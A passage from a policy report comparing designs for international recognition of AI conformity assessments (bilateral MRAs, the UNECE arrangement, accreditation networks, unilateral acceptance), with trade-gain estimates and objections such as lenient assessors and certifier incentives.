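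### The main designs

#### Bilateral agreements, sector by sector

Two governments could negotiate an ordinary MRA for one sector, such as medical software. European and American industry groups want such an agreement for AI. In a joint statement, they cited Article 39 of the AI Act and the global nature of AI supply chains (Orgalim, 2024).

The most detailed plan for a new sector covers machinery and electrical equipment. In *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, Guinea, Sharma and colleagues propose adding an annex for these products to the 1998 transatlantic agreement. More laboratories could then test for each market, and competition between them should reduce prices and waiting times. The annex would cover industrial robots but probably not the X-ray reader.

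Pelkmans thinks such agreements are hard to conclude because trade negotiators look for a deal, while regulators have a duty to protect people at home. A negotiator can exchange a lower tariff on cars for a lower tariff on beef, but a medical regulator can't accept weaker tests in exchange for a tariff cut.

#### An agreement that others can join

In one proposed design, a few governments write one text with published entry conditions, and other countries apply when they are ready. DEFA already lets members join projects at different times, and the European Parliament's proposed coalition could start the same way.

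*The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), by the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, proposes a worldwide agreement in which governments would recognise core safety standards through the UN and the G20. Developers would keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they train, test and monitor their models. Regulators in several countries could then read the same records, although developers would probably object to disclosing their training methods so widely.

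*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a group of countries can build institutions that none could build alone, such as shared certification authorities. It also suggests that they recognise one another's cryptographic attestations, which are digitally signed proofs of what a computer is running. A hospital in Toronto could use one to check that a server in Singapore runs the certified version of the X-ray reader. This would help the hospital detect unannounced updates, but it wouldn't show how many cases the certified version misses.

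A shared agreement replaces many bilateral ones only if its members accept every new member. If Canada trusted Vietnam's assessors but Japan did not, Japan would want the right not to apply the agreement to Vietnam. Each such exception would bring back some of the complexity of bilateral deals.

#### The UNECE arrangement

*Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is a voluntary text that any interested UN member can use. It sorts products and services into three levels of risk. Low-risk products need at most the supplier's own declaration, medium-risk products need a declaration, and high-risk products should have an independent assessment.

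For high-risk products, the text describes how an assessor could test a system whose inner workings are hard to examine:

1. List the hazards that could cause harm.
2. List the situations the system may face.
3. Work out which hazards could occur in each situation.
4. Estimate how severe and how frequent they would be.
5. Choose the most likely and most dangerous situations for testing.
6. Run the tests and judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

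An agency that adopts the arrangement signals that it accepts outside assessments of a product's AI, even if its country has no mutual recognition agreement. Authorities should also require regular independent audits of products already on sale, take failing products off the market and alert other countries to critical failures.

The arrangement would be stricter than the AI Act for some systems. It treats possible harm to fundamental rights as a sign of high risk, so the Tokyo company's recruitment software could need an outside assessor, whereas the EU would let the company do its own assessment.

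The UNECE method sets no pass marks, and it refers to very different kinds of documents, including management standards and ethical guidance. Its example for medical equipment is World Health Organization guidance on large multimodal models, which would do little to help a laboratory measure the sensitivity of an AI system that reads X-rays. The attached declaration commits agencies to propose examples that governments might "eventually" use as a basis for mutual recognition. The method is non-binding, according to UNECE, which planned trial projects for sectors such as medical devices, electrical appliances and toys.

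Since September 2025, an agency has been able to sign the declaration without committing its whole government. Lance Thompson, the secretary of the UNECE working party responsible, told experts that this would make it easier for market surveillance authorities to join. The working party will not hold another official session until 2027.

UNECE has moved faster on self-driving vehicles, which the arrangement leaves out. In June 2026 its vehicle forum adopted global rules with support from China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, credible simulations and continuous monitoring after sale, and vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human.

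The vehicle forum could build on existing treaties. As GlobalAutoRegs shows, the rules exist in two versions, one under the 1958 agreement on mutual acceptance of vehicle approvals and one under a 1998 agreement. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, sets common technical rules but does not provide for recognising approvals. The two countries could therefore support the same safety rules without promising to accept each other's cars.

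#### Accreditation as the shared layer

Faveri and colleagues would build recognition on the networks that already check laboratories and certifiers. In their longer study, they propose a joint certification model in which a company gets one certificate for its management system and another for its product. Governments would encourage firms to apply by favouring certified systems when they buy AI. The plan schedules verification systems for years two to four and wider cross-border recognition for years three to five.

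Under one proposal, countries would share a small set of standards and add their own requirements. It is modelled on the internet's basic protocols, which let very different networks exchange data. The comparison is only partly convincing, because checking whether two computers are communicating is much quicker than deciding whether a medical product is safe enough, which regulators can dispute for years.

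The plan also has little to build on. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found no mutual recognition agreements between competing certification frameworks. Google's charity, Google.org, funded the longer study, and one of its authors works for Armilla AI, which sells AI assessments and insurance. Google and Armilla AI could both benefit from the plan, although that does not make its reasoning wrong.

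#### One-sided acceptance

A government can publish a list of foreign authorities or assessors whose certificates it accepts and set conditions for removing them. IEA (2022), a free-market think tank in London, lists the WTO's qualified duty to accept equivalent foreign results as one route to recognition. Publishing a list needs no negotiation and suits small regulators, as Singapore's shorter route for medical devices approved abroad shows.

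The main drawback of unilateral recognition is that the country's own exporters get nothing in return. If Vietnam accepted European certificates for medical AI, a Vietnamese developer would still need a European assessment to sell in Germany. The government would also have less to offer if it later wanted a mutual recognition agreement.

#### No agreement

Governments could leave the matter to companies, which may build to the strictest market's rules and sell that version everywhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that a separate version for Europe costs €500,000 a year to maintain, while selling the European version elsewhere loses €200,000 in sales. The company will sell the European version everywhere. This saves it the cost of adapting the product, but every country can still demand its own test. Recognising other countries' assessors would avoid repeat tests, but companies would still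 have to adapt their products.

Where no market is the strictest on every point, the firm needs a better product than any one market requires. The X-ray reader, for example, would need at least 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity to meet both the European and the Singaporean rules.

Developers may also move to places with weaker rules, as UNU warns. The danger is limited for products, because the AI Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU. It is greater for rules on how companies develop and secure models before sale. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to face a trade-off between this kind of regulatory shopping and fragmented rules. He thinks countries with similar interests may form clubs, but that high stakes and diverging interests will push countries towards isolation.

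### How large are the gains?

No reliable estimate exists for an agreement on AI assessments, so the available figures come from other products. Guinea and colleagues estimate that their machinery annex would raise American exports to the EU by $11 billion to $32.5 billion and European exports to the United States by $13.8 billion to $42.2 billion. Together, these gains equal roughly 13% to 39% of the two sides' 2022 trade in these products, which totalled $192 billion.

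Guinea and colleagues used a standard model of the world economy to estimate how trade would respond if the proposed annex cut trade costs by either 2% or 6%. They chose these figures after reviewing earlier research, including one estimate that harmonising standards is worth a tariff cut of 2.1 percentage points, and another that differences in standards and norms add 6.5% to costs in electrical machinery. But the annex would leave those differences in place and only make testing easier, so the 6% case looks much too optimistic. Six industry associations from the sectors that would benefit paid for the work, and Guinea and colleagues themselves call the results indicative.

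Studies of past agreements do not rely on assumed savings, but they have to separate an agreement's effect from other causes of trade growth. According to ECIPE, three such studies found that MRAs raised the value of exports by 15% to 40%. Guinea and colleagues cite another, covering 22 manufacturing sectors, in which exports by established firms rose by 50% and those by new exporters by 12.5%. In Baller's telecoms results, by contrast, new exporters gained and established ones hardly did, so it would be unwise to apply either result to AI.

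In a 2016 survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, firms reported over 2,300 problems with conformity assessment. More than 90% involved procedures, such as having to use a laboratory in the importing country, and few involved firms being unable to meet the technical rules. This is consistent with Pelkmans, because the survey counted complaints and he compared costs. A firm may spend far more on redesigning a product than on testing it, yet find the test more annoying.

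The gains would probably matter most to small firms. According to ECIPE, small and medium-sized EU exporters sold less than €1 million abroad on average in 2020, while larger ones sold more than €25 million. The hypothetical €100,000 assessment would therefore cost the average smaller exporter more than 10% of its export sales, and the average larger one less than 0.4%.

### Objections and replies

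#### Lenient assessors

If many assessors can issue a valid certificate, a firm with a poor product will look for the least careful one. Suppose that nine of ten assessors catch 90% of unsafe products and the tenth catches 60%. If 100 unsafe products are spread evenly among them, 13 are certified. If all the firms choose the tenth assessor, 40 are certified.

Defenders of recognition point to peer review and the power to suspend an assessor. Both help, but suspension normally comes after someone has noticed a failure, when patients may already have been harmed. Regular proficiency tests with deliberately flawed software would work sooner, because they would probably expose a weak assessor before it had approved many real products.

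#### Room for stricter laws

Civil society groups worry that a trade agreement will discourage governments from tightening their laws later. AI law may well need tightening. For example, the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute for the digital society, argues that the AI Act's assessment procedures leave an accountability gap, and recommends mandatory, periodic outside audits.

An agreement to recognise assessors should not prevent such a reform, because foreign assessors would have to apply the new law. More outside audits would make the agreement more useful. The objection is stronger against an agreement to recognise rules. If the EU had accepted Singapore's rules for medical AI and then raised its own standard, it would have to keep the old standard for imports or withdraw the access it had promised. Exceptions for health and safety make withdrawal legally easier, and a review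 every two years would make it politically easier, but ministers might still hesitate to upset a trading partner.

#### Countries left outside

An agreement between rich countries can take business from firms elsewhere. In Guinea and colleagues' model, China's exports of the covered products to the EU and the United States fall by $6.5 billion to $19.4 billion. They present this as an advantage because it would reduce dependence on China. But Vietnam, Malaysia and Mexico are also important suppliers of these goods to the United States, and their firms would face the same disadvantage.

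Open accession answers this objection only for countries that can afford to qualify. Suppose a laboratory for medical AI costs €2 million a year to run. If it serves ten local products a year, the cost is €200,000 per product. If several ASEAN countries share it and it serves 100, the cost falls to €20,000. Wealthier members could therefore do more for poorer ones by paying for a regional laboratory than by inviting them to apply individually. UNU also recommends basing national laws on international standards, so that countries with small regulators do not have to design a whole system. That helps only if the standards fit local conditions, and Faveri and colleagues note that poorer countries and small firms have little say in writing them.

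#### Who pays the certifier

Certifiers usually earn their fees from the companies they assess, so strict ones may lose customers. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. French courts held the certifier liable to some victims, but Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim. Liability is therefore a weaker protection across borders than it seems, unless an agreement specifies which courts can hear claims and requires assessors to carry insurance.

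Changing how certifiers are chosen and paid may work better. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI agreement could assign assessors in the same way, though firms could no longer choose one who knows their product.

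#### Assessment as a trade barrier

The technology policy think tank ITIF objects to compulsory AI assessment itself. Its *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission’s White Paper* (2020) argued that the EU's plan would reduce trade, suited physical goods better than AI, and might force companies to disclose source code. ITIF also accused the EU of hypocrisy for requiring notified bodies to be located in the EU while opposing similar restrictions abroad.

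ITIF was criticising an early outline, and the final law is milder in some ways, since it lets many providers assess themselves. Article 39 allows foreign assessors if the EU has an agreement with their country, but an opinion piece in The Hill criticised the Act for containing almost nothing else about accepting their work. No such agreement exists yet for AI, so ITIF's complaint about location still holds in practice. Its warning about too few European assessors and missing standards was also sound, given that the EU had to postpone its requirements.

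WTO law already limits excessive assessment of goods. Article 5.1.2 of the TBT Agreement says that an assessment must not be stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence that a product complies, considering the risks if it does not. Requiring an outside assessment of the X-ray reader should easily pass this test, because a missed case can kill, while requiring one for software that sorts holiday photos would probably fail. The test does not support ITIF's broader claim that compulsory assessment is the wrong approach to AI.

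### Which design tolerates different data and security laws?

The designs differ in how much information has to cross a border before a certificate can.

| Design | What crosses the border | Tolerance of different laws |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral MRA | Certificates, and often test data or logs | Medium, because two governments can agree terms for one type of data |
| Open agreement | The same, among all members | Low if assessors need foreign data, because ten members have 90 one-way routes for it |
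| UNECE arrangement | Shared principles, alerts and perhaps certificates | High, because signatories promise little |
| Accreditation | Test methods, peer reviews and certificates | High, if assessors test where the data is |
| One-sided acceptance | Certificates | High, until the importing regulator asks for the evidence |
| No agreement | The product | Complete, but firms pay for every assessment |

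Accreditation combined with local testing probably tolerates the largest differences between blocs' rules of any design that could save firms a test, because test reports can cross the border while the scans stay in the hospitals. Governments can also still reject a supplier on security grounds.

The drawback of that tolerance is that no regulator has to accept the reports. It also doesn't extend to assessors that a country distrusts, as the United States distrusts Chinese state-owned laboratories.

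One-sided acceptance works well until a certified product fails and the accepting country has to investigate. If Vietnam relied on a foreign certificate for AI software that reads X-rays, and the software then missed dozens of cases, Vietnam's regulator would need the test records and perhaps the scans. The foreign country's privacy law might prevent the assessor from sending them. Vietnam could withdraw the product at once, but it might never find out whether the software, the test or the local scanners caused the errors.
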